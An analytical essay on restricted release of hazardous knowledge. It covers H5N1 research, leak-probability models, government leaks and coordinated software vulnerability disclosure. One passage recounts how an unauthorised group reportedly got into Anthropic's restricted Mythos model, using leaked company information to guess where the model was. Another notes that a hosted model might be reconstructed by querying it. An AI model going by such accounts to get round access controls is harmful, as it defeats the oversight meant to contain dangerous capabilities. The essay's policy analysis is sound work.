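# Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept secret: the leak argument for and against restricted release

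## The leak argument and the choice it poses

Some true information, such as a method for making a virus more contagious or a trained AI model that is good at finding ways into other people's computers, could help someone cause serious harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that true information, by spreading, will do harm or enable someone to do it. Anyone who holds hazardous information has to decide who else may have it. The holder can publish it, or practise near-total secrecy, which means keeping it inside the smallest group that can work with it and hiding even that it exists. A third option is restricted release, which gives the information, or the use of a model, only to selected recipients. The leak argument is an objection to restricted release. People who make it say that information shared widely enough to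 be useful will eventually reach everyone, so the holder must choose between publication and near-total secrecy.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, made the leak argument in December 2011. His team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of his paper and a similar one, but was content for him to share those details privately. The World, an American news programme, reported Fouchier's reply that as many as 100 organisations needed the data and that it would be "on the street eventually". In an interview with Carvajal (2011), *Security in Flu Study Was Paramount, Scientist Says*, he put the numbers at well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts,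 and said that information gets out as soon as more than ten people share it. He concluded that "the only solution is to publish in detail", though he agreed to follow the board's advice for the time being.

The same thought came up in April 2026 about Mythos, an AI model skilled at finding flaws in software. Its developer, Anthropic, had given about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release. Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders in a private chat group had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*) that "it was bound to happen." He thought that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, and that each person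 added made a leak more likely.

Fouchier and Lindner drew opposite lessons from nearly the same observation. Fouchier wanted to publish, while Lindner wanted companies to tighten access to their most vital systems. Neither offered a measurement. Fouchier's figure of ten people is a rule of thumb, and Lindner was explaining a leak that had already happened, which is easier than predicting one.

### The argument in premises

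Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Hazardous information does defenders little good unless many of them have it.
2. Once many people have it, somebody will leak it, whether by disclosure, accident or theft.
3. A leaked secret does at least as much harm as a published one.
4. So the only sensible policies are near-total secrecy and publication.

Fouchier had good reason to say that many defenders needed his data. Laboratories watching for H5N1 in countries with outbreaks had to know which mutations to look for, and others had to test whether existing vaccines and drugs worked against a virus adapted to mammals. In other cases, far fewer people need the information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of a weakness in a website, which the people who run the site can fix centrally by changing its code, so hardly anyone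 else has to know about it.

The statement that somebody will leak the secret leaves out when it will happen, and the timing is important. People tend to conflate three claims: that a leak will happen eventually, that it will happen soon enough to matter, and that it will do more harm than publication would have done.

In the 1950s, the mathematician Norbert Wiener accepted that any scientific secret would eventually leak. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, he called its spread "merely a matter of time" and thought a decade was a long time to keep one. But the same chapter shows why secrecy can still be useful, since a secret only has to last until the enemy can no longer profit from it. Wiener observed that orders for a small unit in combat are out of date within an hour or two, so it hardly matters if the enemy can read them after three hours. The cipher for a whole campaign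 has to hold much longer.

A leak therefore comes soon enough to matter if it happens within the fixing time, which is how long defenders need, once they know of a weakness, to remove it or build protection. Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist at the University of Hong Kong, reasoned this way about Fouchier's virus in *The fight over flu* (2012), by Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner and others. Yuen granted that withholding the details would not stop a determined group or state from making such a virus, but said it would "buy some time" to find and stockpile antiviral drugs and vaccines. AI researchers have had the same disagreement. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes sceptics who expect some other group to release a technology anyway, and the reply that even a delay can make a substantial difference if defenders use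 it. Bostrom suggests, without testing the idea, that military secrets may leak faster as the gap between the leader and its rivals grows, so that a country perhaps cannot stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead, however careful it is.

The claim that a leak does more harm than publication is the least obvious of the three, and it depends on timing. Let *P* be the number of weeks needed to fix the weakness when everybody knows of it, *R* the number when only the selected recipients know, and *L* the number of weeks until the leak. After publication, attackers have *P* weeks to exploit the weakness. After a restricted release they have *R* − *L* weeks, or none if the fix comes before the leak. Restricted release therefore gives attackers more time only when *L* is less than *R* − *P*.

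Suppose the fix takes eight weeks whoever works on it. If the secret leaks after three weeks, people are exposed for five weeks instead of the eight that would have followed publication, so restricted release still leaves them better off. Now suppose the selected recipients are too few, or the wrong people, and need twenty weeks. The same leak then exposes people for seventeen weeks, compared with eight under publication. The leak argument holds only in the second case. It also assumes that nobody notices the leak, because a holder who noticed could publish at once and let everyone else help.

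Sometimes there is no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without making either safer, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a bunker. When there is no protection to wait for, *P* and *R* are both endless, so every year before a leak is a year gained, and publication would have lost that year without any benefit in return.

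The harm from a leak depends on who receives it, which the arithmetic leaves out when it treats a leaked secret as equal to a published one. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A state intelligence service that can steal a secret may also be able to work it out. A small criminal group often can do neither, so it may get the knowledge only if somebody publishes it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, draw a similar distinction. They see little harm in sharing what is easy to discover if the likely wrongdoers are few and sophisticated, but think publicising it can be risky if they are many and unskilled, because most of them would not have discovered it alone.

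The reported Mythos leak reached a handful of people, who according to Bloomberg had not used the model for cyberattacks. Lindner thought that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a reasonable suspicion about a capable adversary, but he offered no separate evidence for it, and even if he was right, the model would still not be available to everyone.

So the certainty of an eventual leak does not settle the choice, and someone who believes that every secret gets out could still favour restricted release. Restricted release is worse than publication if the leak comes early and the selected recipients are slow to act, or if the information leaks quietly to attackers while most defenders still lack it. It is better than near-total secrecy only if the recipients gain enough protection before a leak to justify the added risk of one.

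### The options between secrecy and publication

A holder has many more than three policies to choose from. The most detailed scale comes from work on AI. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels:

- fully closed, with no access for outsiders
- gradual or staged access, in which the developer releases in steps and watches for harm between them
- hosted access, in which people use a model that stays on the developer's machines
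- access through the cloud or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests to the model
- downloadable, so that people can run their own copy
- fully open

For that reason *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the usual choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy". It also distinguishes fully open models from merely downloadable ones, a difference that the phrase "open source" tends to blur. The developer of a fully open model publishes the source code, training data, documentation and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer of a downloadable model usually publishes the weights and the design but withholds other parts.

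Whittlestone and Ovadya prefer to divide the decision into content (what the holder releases), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). This is often more useful because each part can vary separately. Under an embargo, for example, recipients agree to keep information private until a set date, so distribution is limited only until then. Fouchier's choice also looks less stark when divided this way. He told Carvajal that the basic message, that H5N1 can become airborne between mammals, could go out without any detail. Only the mutations and methods raised the question of who should receive them.

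Lewis and colleagues object to treating disclosure as a single scale from openness to secrecy. They argue that the right degree of disclosure depends on who is likely to use the information as well as what it contains, and that both full openness and full secrecy can backfire. They want people who hold dangerous information to disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors, and they call for more options between the two extremes. If they are right, the leak argument considers too few options.

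### What there is to keep secret

How a secret escapes, and whether its holder can do anything afterwards, depends on the kind of secret. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, which comes from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, which comes from a general idea that a prepared reader can work out alone. For the leak argument, it helps to add two more kinds, the finished object and the use of a running service.

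| What the holder keeps back | Example | How outsiders get it | Can the holder recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | An atomic bomb works | An announcement, a visible use or a good guess | No |
| How to do it | Mutations and laboratory methods | Talk, copied documents or their own research | No, though users still need skill and equipment |
| The finished object | A virus sample, model weights | Theft or copying | Rarely, since copies multiply |
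| Use of a running service | Questions put to a hosted AI model | Stolen or borrowed access | Yes, once the holder notices |

Of these, the knowledge that something is possible is the hardest to restrict to a few people. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. In his view, the only secret about the atomic bomb that its makers might have kept was that they could build it, and they revealed this to every potential enemy by using it. Fouchier had likewise presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the advisory board gave its advice, so a restricted release could protect at most the method.

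Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. He calls the wider danger an attention hazard, meaning that drawing notice to a potent idea adds to the risk even when the idea is already public. Lewis and colleagues cite two historical cases. Japan took the public repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a bioweapons programme.

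Someone who obtains a leaked method still has to carry it out. Fouchier told Carvajal that the best American government laboratories could repeat his experiment in weeks, while terrorist groups or rogue countries would need years. This is in tension with his case for publication, though perhaps less than it first appears, because he also thought that terrorists had much easier weapons available and would not bother with this one. A leaked finished object removes most of that work. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a research paper's main insight is most useful to highly capable actors, its code to less capable ones, and the model weights to anyone who lacks the money to train a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

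With a running service, the developer keeps the weights and lets people send requests, an arrangement known as structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. In April 2026, according to the published account, an unauthorised group gained this kind of access to Anthropic's model Mythos. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group used previously leaked information about the company's practices to guess where the model was. Anthropic could in principle shut such people out, which nobody can do to the readers of a leaked paper. But it has to find them first, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group had used Mythos continuously and still had access.

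Some holders of a method can control access to it instead of handing out copies. John Steinbruner, who directed a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, proposed in the same set of comments on the flu papers that approved experts could read the full text only on a screen, while a database recored who had seen it and what they did with it. He accepted that this would not give complete protection. An expert who has read about a mutation can still remember it after losing access to the text.

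### The 2018 proposal to share within a circle

AI researchers took up restricted release as a general policy in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Among several ideas for further study, the paper suggested that researchers might share some kinds of results only within a predetermined set of people and organisations. Members would have to maintain good information security and follow ethical norms, and might have to accept random inspections by one another or by an outside body. The nearest existing model was the centres through which companies exchange information about cyberattacks. If members analysed a result and found no harm in sharing it more widely, they would publish it.

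One of their examples was AI research on breaking into computers, which trusted organisations could use to find vulnerabilities but which would be harmful if shared more widely. The Mythos release came close to this eight years later, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was one of the 26 authors. Brundage and colleagues also discussed "central access licensing", in which customers use a capability through a provider without receiving the code. They warned that an outsider may be able to reconstruct the underlying technology by asking the model enough questions.

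They wrote that limiting the spread of code was "unlikely to succeed fully" because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced actors could turn to espionage. They still thought that a combination of measures, including responsible disclosure and more secure systems, could reduce the risk from less capable actors. On this view, the leak argument is right that a leak will eventually happen but wrong that it is as bad as publication. They left much open, including how to judge whether a member is trustworthy and whether the rules should cover informal notes as well as papers and code.

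A more recent version of restricted release divides the content as well as the audience. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the general findings of AI risk models broadly while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail each audience received to depend on its security clearance or legal mandate. Far fewer people would then hold the dangerous details than would benefit from the work, which weakens the premise that useful sharing needs many recipients. This approach works only where the useful information can be separated from the dangerous information. In Fouchier's case it largely could not, because the mutations that a surveillance laboratory had to look for were among the details the advisory board wanted to withhold.

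## How the chance of a leak grows with people and time

Fouchier's rule of ten people and Lindner's remark about thousands of employees are both based on the idea that every extra person makes a leak more likely. Simple arithmetic shows how much more likely, and over what period.

### The basic formula

Suppose that each of *N* people who hold a secret has the same small chance *p* of leaking it in any one year, and that nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's. One person keeps the secret for one year with a chance of 1 − *p*. For everybody to keep it for *t* years, this has to happen *N* × *t* times without a failure, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). The chance of at least one leak is therefore

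1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), or about 1 − e^(−*pNt*) when *p* is small.

This example assumes that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*p*) of leaking the secret in a given year. Nobody has measured *p*, and this value is chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Fifty people then have a 0.5% chance of a leak in one year and 2.5% in five years. For 5,000 people, the chances are 39% and 92%. With *N* people, a leak becomes more likely than not after 0.69/(*pN*) years, which is about 139 years for the smaller group and 17 months for the larger one.

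The risk is much smaller when a weakness only has to stay secret until defenders fix it. If the fix takes eight weeks, even the group of 5,000 has only about a 7% chance of leaking the weakness in that time.

Fouchier's rule of thumb would require people to be much less reliable than assumed here. For ten people to have an even chance of a leak within a year, each would need a yearly chance of leaking of about 1 in 15, nearly 700 times the assumed 1 in 10,000. His estimate of 1,000 experts supports his case better. At the assumed rate, a group that size would have about a 10% chance of a leak in the first year and 39% over five years.

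The product *pN* covers only leaks. Outsiders may also discover the information independently. The loss rate is the chance per month or year that they get it either way.

### Grimes's estimate from exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. He assumed that the conspirators mostly want to keep quiet, that a leak from any one of them exposes the whole conspiracy, and that outsiders play no part in exposing it.

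His model differs slightly from the basic formula. He set the expected number of failures per year at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* and the chance of exposure after *t* years at 1 − e^(−*t* × that number). The two give almost the same answer for a few thousand people and a very small *p*, but they diverge for huge groups because his yearly figure can never exceed one. In his model, the chance of exposure therefore takes at least about three years to reach 95%, however many people know. He calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would reach that level in 3.68 years, whereas the basic formula with the same *p* gives 1.8 years.

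Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's crime laboratory, exposed its unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for *p*.

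| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 245,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

He meant these estimates as lower bounds, so he used high counts of the people who knew. The 30,000 is the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be a hundred times higher. For his main results he used the lowest of the three estimates, and still found that a group could have no more than 1,257 members to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for ten years, and no more than 125 to do so for a century.

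The assumed 1 in 10,000 falls between his lowest and highest estimates, which slightly supports it, but the range is too wide to settle anything about restricted release. For 5,000 people over five years, the basic formula gives a 10% chance of a leak with his lowest estimate and a 99.8% chance with his highest.

Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had put a changing failure rate into an equation that works only for a constant one. This affected his calculations for groups that shrink as members die. His curves showed the chance that such a secret had already come out rising and then falling, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. In March, Grimes replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time (*Correction*, 2016). He had originally written that a one-off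 conspiracy of about 650 people, with an average age of 40, would pass a 5% chance of failure. The corrected figure was about 1,328 people within ten years. His results for groups of constant size, on which his conclusions relied, did not change.

The other criticisms are harder to fix. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could get a general value of *p* from three cases when one gave a value more than 50 times the others. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Both have a point. A low *p* is a safe assumption for Grimes's argument that a huge hoax would fail, but someone deciding whether to trust 1,000 people with a virus sequence needs to know the actual value.

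Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the size of an institution is almost no guide to how many people could expose a secret inside it. He also disputes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but his disclosure had little effect. Snowden succeeded seven years later because he had proof. Grimes's dates therefore record when the public accepted a story, which can be long after the first insider talked. A laboratory method can be used without public acceptance, since whoever receives it can try it out. This is a reason to think Grimes's method puts *p* too low for hazardous information.

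However, people have less motive to leak dangerous knowledge than to expose Grimes's three secrets, which were revealed by people who believed they were exposing serious wrongdoing. A virologist who knows which mutations make a flu virus airborne has no comparable reason to tell the world, unless she thinks withholding them is itself wrong.

### The secrets missing from the data

Grimes could use only secrets that came out. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so nobody knows what share of all secrets come out.

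The error can be large. Suppose ten agencies each run a secret programme with 5,000 people for six years, and one of the ten programmes is exposed. An analyst who knew only about that one, and assumed as Grimes did that it had an even chance of exposure, would use the basic formula to put *p* at about 1 in 43,000. Someone who knew about all ten would put it at about 1 in 285,000, more than six times lower. Grimes acknowledged that his sample might make *p* too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate also came out, so it cannot correct for the secrets that stayed hidden.

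Thefts that nobody notices make leaks look rarer than they are. According to Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (2017), John Walker, who worked with codes in the US Navy, spied for 20 years before he was caught in 1985. Anyone counting leaks in 1984 would have missed the secrets he sold. Even thefts that the authorities have discovered may not appear in public data. An earlier study of 150 American espionage cases by Herbig and Martin Wiskoff, quoted by History News Network, warned that government records held more cases that only people with clearance could see.

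Known leaks are a biased measure of how often secrets fail, and the bias runs in both directions. Nobody knows the size of either error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The net error probably also varies with the kind of secret, since people who expose a scandal want everyone to know, whereas a foreign service that steals a weapon design has good reason to hide the theft.

### When one person's leak depends on another's

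The basic formula assumes that everyone who holds a secret is equally likely to leak it and acts independently. Differences between people are fairly easy to handle, because *pN* can be replaced by the sum of their individual chances. If a thousand people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking in a year, the total is 1%. Adding just five people who each have a 1 in 100 chance raises it to 6%.

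The legal scholar David Pozen makes a similar point without the arithmetic in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), which classifies government secrets by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know, the secret is fairly safe, because intelligence officers have similar backgrounds and are good at hiding things. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers may make it much less safe, since their main duty is to enforce the law and they may take their objections to other officials. A restricted release to companies, universities and several governments also shares the secret among people with different backgrounds and duties.

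Large groups may also contain less careful people on average. The Noisy Channel's *The Secret May Be to Keep Fewer Secrets* (2010) applied much the same formula to companies and suggested that each person's chance of leaking, *p*, rises with the number of employees, because people in a large organisation often feel they have less stake in its success. If so, doubling the number of people who know a secret more than doubles the yearly risk of a leak.

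People in one organisation also react to the same events. For example, 5,000 employees might be equally likely to be all content, in which case nobody leaks, or all disaffected, in which case each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking each year. The average yearly chance per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 50%, compared with 92% when people act independently. Shared morale makes it more likely that nobody leaks, but if morale fails, several people may leak at around the same time.

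The formula is even less accurate for secrets kept on a shared computer system, because a single break-in can expose everything whether 50 people have access or 5,000. In 2015, hackers took the records of 22 million US government employees and their relatives from the Office of Personnel Management. Suppose a system holding a secret has a 2% chance of being broken into each year, and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret. With 50 users, the total yearly risk is about 2.5%. Cutting the number of users to five lowers it only to about 2.05%. Past a certain point, securing the system reduces the risk more than removing people does.

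Splitting a secret into parts can help much more. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how planners divided operations so that any one leak would reveal little. Suppose five separate groups of 1,000 people each hold one part of a secret. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, each part has a 39% chance of leaking in five years. The chance that at least one part leaks is still 92%, but the chance that all five do is only 0.9%.

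That calculation assumes that each part is useless alone, that the parts leak independently and that nobody can guess a missing one. All three assumptions often fail when journalists investigate. In 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, complained that a reporter had pieced together confidential policy from many conversations with officials who each gave him "a little of the story".

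### Deliberate and accidental leaks

Bernanke's complaint comes from Mark Fenster's *The Implausibility of Secrecy* (2014), a legal study of how information escapes from the US government. Fenster distinguishes deliberate leaks from accidental ones, and different precautions work against each.

Many deliberate leaks come from senior officials, who pass information to reporters to put pressure on rivals or improve their own reputations, often with their superiors' approval. Officials lower down leak too, although they risk their careers and sometimes prosecution. Other leaks are accidental. The NSA once posted an internal research article on the web without removing the classified parts, then hastily declassified it to cover up the mistake. The Food and Drug Administration monitored the emails of dissident employees, and a contractor put documents from the programme on a public website.

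The categories overlap in some of the largest cases. Chelsea Manning deliberately copied the military and diplomatic documents that WikiLeaks published, but could do so only because the government had given a great many people access and its security system did not detect the copying. In such cases, the number of people who can access a file, and how much each can take undetected, may matter more than how many people need it.

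Scholars disagree about why governments tolerate so many deliberate leaks. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen argues that officials rarely enforce the laws against leaking partly because they have "overlapping interests in maintaining a permissive culture" (quoted in FAS 2013). Sagar (2013) replies that legal, technological and political constraints that are easy to underestimate also prevent the executive from stopping leaks.

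This dispute affects how far we can use government leaks as evidence about hazardous information. If Pozen is right, many government leaks happen because powerful people find leaking useful. Few officials would gain anything by leaking a method for making a pathogen, so deliberate leaks of such a secret could be much rarer. If, as Sagar's reply suggests, leaks happen mainly because large organisations cannot control their own people and files, a laboratory or an AI company should expect much the same trouble. Accidental leaks are even less reassuring, because someone can carelessly upload any kind of file.

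Outsiders can also steal secrets, which Grimes's model leaves out. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* describes how a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI stole files from one of the bureau's field offices and gave them to the press.

Fenster concludes that officials can often delay the exposure of even their most closely held secrets but cannot prevent it entirely. His example is the NSA's warrantless surveillance of communications inside the United States, which began in 2002 and stayed secret from the public until *The New York Times* revealed it in 2005. He counts this as a failure of secrecy, but three years would be more than enough for someone who needs to keep a weakness secret only for the few months it takes to fix.

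### Whether secrets now last less long

If leaks have become more frequent, old cases will make restricted release look safer than it is. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, Swire (2015) argued that secrets that once would have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out much sooner. By half-life he meant, loosely, how long a typical secret lasts. In the basic formula, that time halves if either the number of people who know the secret or each person's chance of leaking it doubles.

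Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who had served on a government review of surveillance, gave his reasons in a preview on the website Just Security. One is that computing has made leaks easier to publish. Daniel Ellsberg struggled to get the Pentagon Papers into print in 1971, but WikiLeaks could post any number of files without a newspaper's help. Outsiders can also combine small clues, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

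Leaks are also more likely because of who now keeps the secrets. Intelligence agencies rely more on contractors, who may feel little loyalty and sometimes list the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn when looking for work. The agencies also need technical staff from a culture that distrusts secrecy. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence community called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90% of its employees would. In *Government Secrecy and the Generation Gap*, Schneier expected younger workers who handle secrets to have less job security and believe more strongly in openness.

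Swire's last reason is specific to spying. Agencies now break into devices and networks that ordinary people use, which risks detection and gives insiders a reason to object. They also depend on many small companies with no history of keeping government secrets. These practices explain why surveillance programmes might become public sooner, but they have little bearing on a flu experiment or an unpublished software flaw.

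Some evidence supports Swire. In *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, Joseph and Poznansky (2018) studied declassified American attempts to undermine foreign governments during the Cold War. They found that leaders were less likely to act covertly in countries with dense communications networks, and the result held for five measures of those networks. This suggests that leaders expected technology to expose them. The study does not show how long secrets lasted, and its data end before the changes Swire had in mind.

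Other work suggests that secret-keepers adapt. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* notes that covert action once had to stay small to remain deniable, but the relative anonymity of the internet allows similar activities on a much larger scale. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) describes how governments pair an ineffective public action with an effective secret one, so that people have another explanation for the result. Both works concern hiding who did something, which is easier than keeping a copied file from spreading.

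The main weakness in Swire's argument is that he gives examples but no count of how long secrets last. A fair count would be hard to make, because a list of leaked programmes drawn up in 2015 could include one that started in 1960 and stayed secret for forty years, but could include one that started in 2010 only if it leaked within five. Recent secrets that have leaked will therefore look short-lived even if the leak rate has not changed. Swire is more convincing about what happens after a leak, since a file that one newspaper might once have held back can now reach everyone within hours.

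## Software flaws disclosed early to a vetted few

Software security has decades of practice in restricted release. People who find flaws in programs routinely tell a few selected parties first and everyone else later, and they often publish the dates afterwards, which shows how long their secrets lasted. The usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, has five steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw and privately tells the organisation that makes the software.
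2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, new code that removes it.
3. The maker or the finder warns selected others under embargo, such as companies that package the software for users or sell products that can block attacks.
4. On an agreed date, they all publish the patch.
5. Attackers compare the old program with the patched one to work out what the flaw was. They try to build an exploit, meaning a working attack, while users install the patch.

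A software embargo always ends in publication, because anyone who studies the patch can work out the flaw from it. The embargo's value depends on how many people have protection by then and how quickly the rest can get it.

### Full disclosure and its critics

Security researchers made a version of Fouchier's argument twenty years before he did. After a worm disabled much of the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a coordination centre, CERT, which passed reports of flaws to software makers and kept them private until a fix existed. Critics complained that makers who faced no publicity left flaws unrepaired for months or years. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted full details of flaws for anyone to read. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about a flaw already, that users could protect themselves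 only if they knew too, and that only embarrassment made companies act.

Scott Culp of Microsoft replied in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He argued that published instructions let people launch attacks they could not have written themselves, and pointed to Code Red and other recent worms, which used flaws that researchers had described in detail. But Microsoft had released the patch for Code Red's flaw about a month before the worm spread. The victims had not installed the patch, so a longer embargo would not have protected them.

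Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure with a deadline, after which the finder publishes whether or not a patch exists. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, has used 90 days for most of its history. There is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The threat of publication seems to work too. Of the 376 flaws Project Zero reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021, makers had fixed 351 by early 2022. These figures don't show how often the secrets leaked in the meantime.

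### Kaminsky's flaw in the internet's name system

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find one another. An attacker could use it to send people who had typed the right address to a false site. The flaw affected name-server software from many makers, so a patch from one would have exposed the others. On 31 March, 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a joint repair, and the flaw stayed secret for more than three months, until the makers released their patches together on 8 July.

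Kaminsky then tried to withhold the details for another month, until a conference talk on 6 August, to give network operators time to install the patches. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public. Some doubted that the flaw was new until he explained it to them privately. One of those he told was Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a nearly correct guess. Matasano then posted, apparently by accident, an explanation it had prepared in advance. The company soon took it down, but copies had spread, and two days later researchers released exploit code.

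The details had therefore stayed private for 13 of the planned 29 days, and many operators used that time to patch their servers. Kaminsky's website let visitors test whether the server they relied on was vulnerable. The share of tests that found the flaw fell from 86% in the first five days to 52% by 24 July. People who bother to run such a test are probably more careful than average, so the share of all users at risk was likely higher. The best-known attack came at the end of July, when someone tampered with an AT&T server in Texas and sent some of its users to a page of advertisements instead of Google.

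The leak came when operators could already protect themselves, and through a person Kaminsky had told only to settle an argument. A leak while the makers were still writing patches would have been far worse.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since October 2008, Microsoft has used the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to tell security companies about flaws before the monthly patches come out, so that their products can recognise attacks in time. Members sign a confidentiality agreement and get between a day and about two weeks of notice.

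On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Within days, exploit code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written for his own confidential report. In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, from its early-disclosure programme for breaking its agreement. The public code could crash a computer but not take it over, and the worm many people feared never appeared. Because the code surfaced after the patch, the leak mainly left slow users less time to install it, although the public does not know who had the code earlier.

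The 2025 inquiry concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in May. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a MAPP member, said that Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before it released the patches. The patches were incomplete, and attackers got round them. From about 18 July, they broke into roughly 400 systems, according to the security firm Eye Security. Microsoft blamed groups linked to China and investigated whether a MAPP member had tipped them off.

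The dates are consistent with a leak, but also with attackers finding the flaws on their own or learning something from the contest. Most of the known break-ins came after 8 July, when anyone could study the patches and see what they failed to fix, so a sound patch would probably have prevented more harm than an embargo with no leaks.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped sending sample exploit code to companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government, including China. These companies would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to a ministry within two days, so even a company that wants to honour an embargo may come under pressure to pass information on. Microsoft's limits reduce what such a company has to pass on, but they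 leave the company's customers with less protection on the day of the patch.

MAPP also allows a rough count of embargoes that held, which is hard to get elsewhere. Microsoft ran about 200 monthly rounds between October 2008 and July 2025. It confirmed one leak, in 2012, and reportedly investigated two other possible leaks, one involving SharePoint and one involving its Exchange email software in 2021. That is about 0.5% of rounds, or 1.5% if both suspected leaks were real. The true rate may be higher, since some leaks go unnoticed. Many rounds also contained nothing an attacker would have worked hard to steal.

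### The Linux distributors' list

Linux is a free operating system that many organisations, called distributors, package in their own versions. A flaw in a shared component affects all of them, so they run private mailing lists to share warnings before flaws are made public. Marcus Meissner, who administered the oldest list, vendor-sec, announced in March 2011 that someone had broken into its server and had probably been reading embargoed messages. The intruder then came back and wrecked the machine, and the members closed the list.

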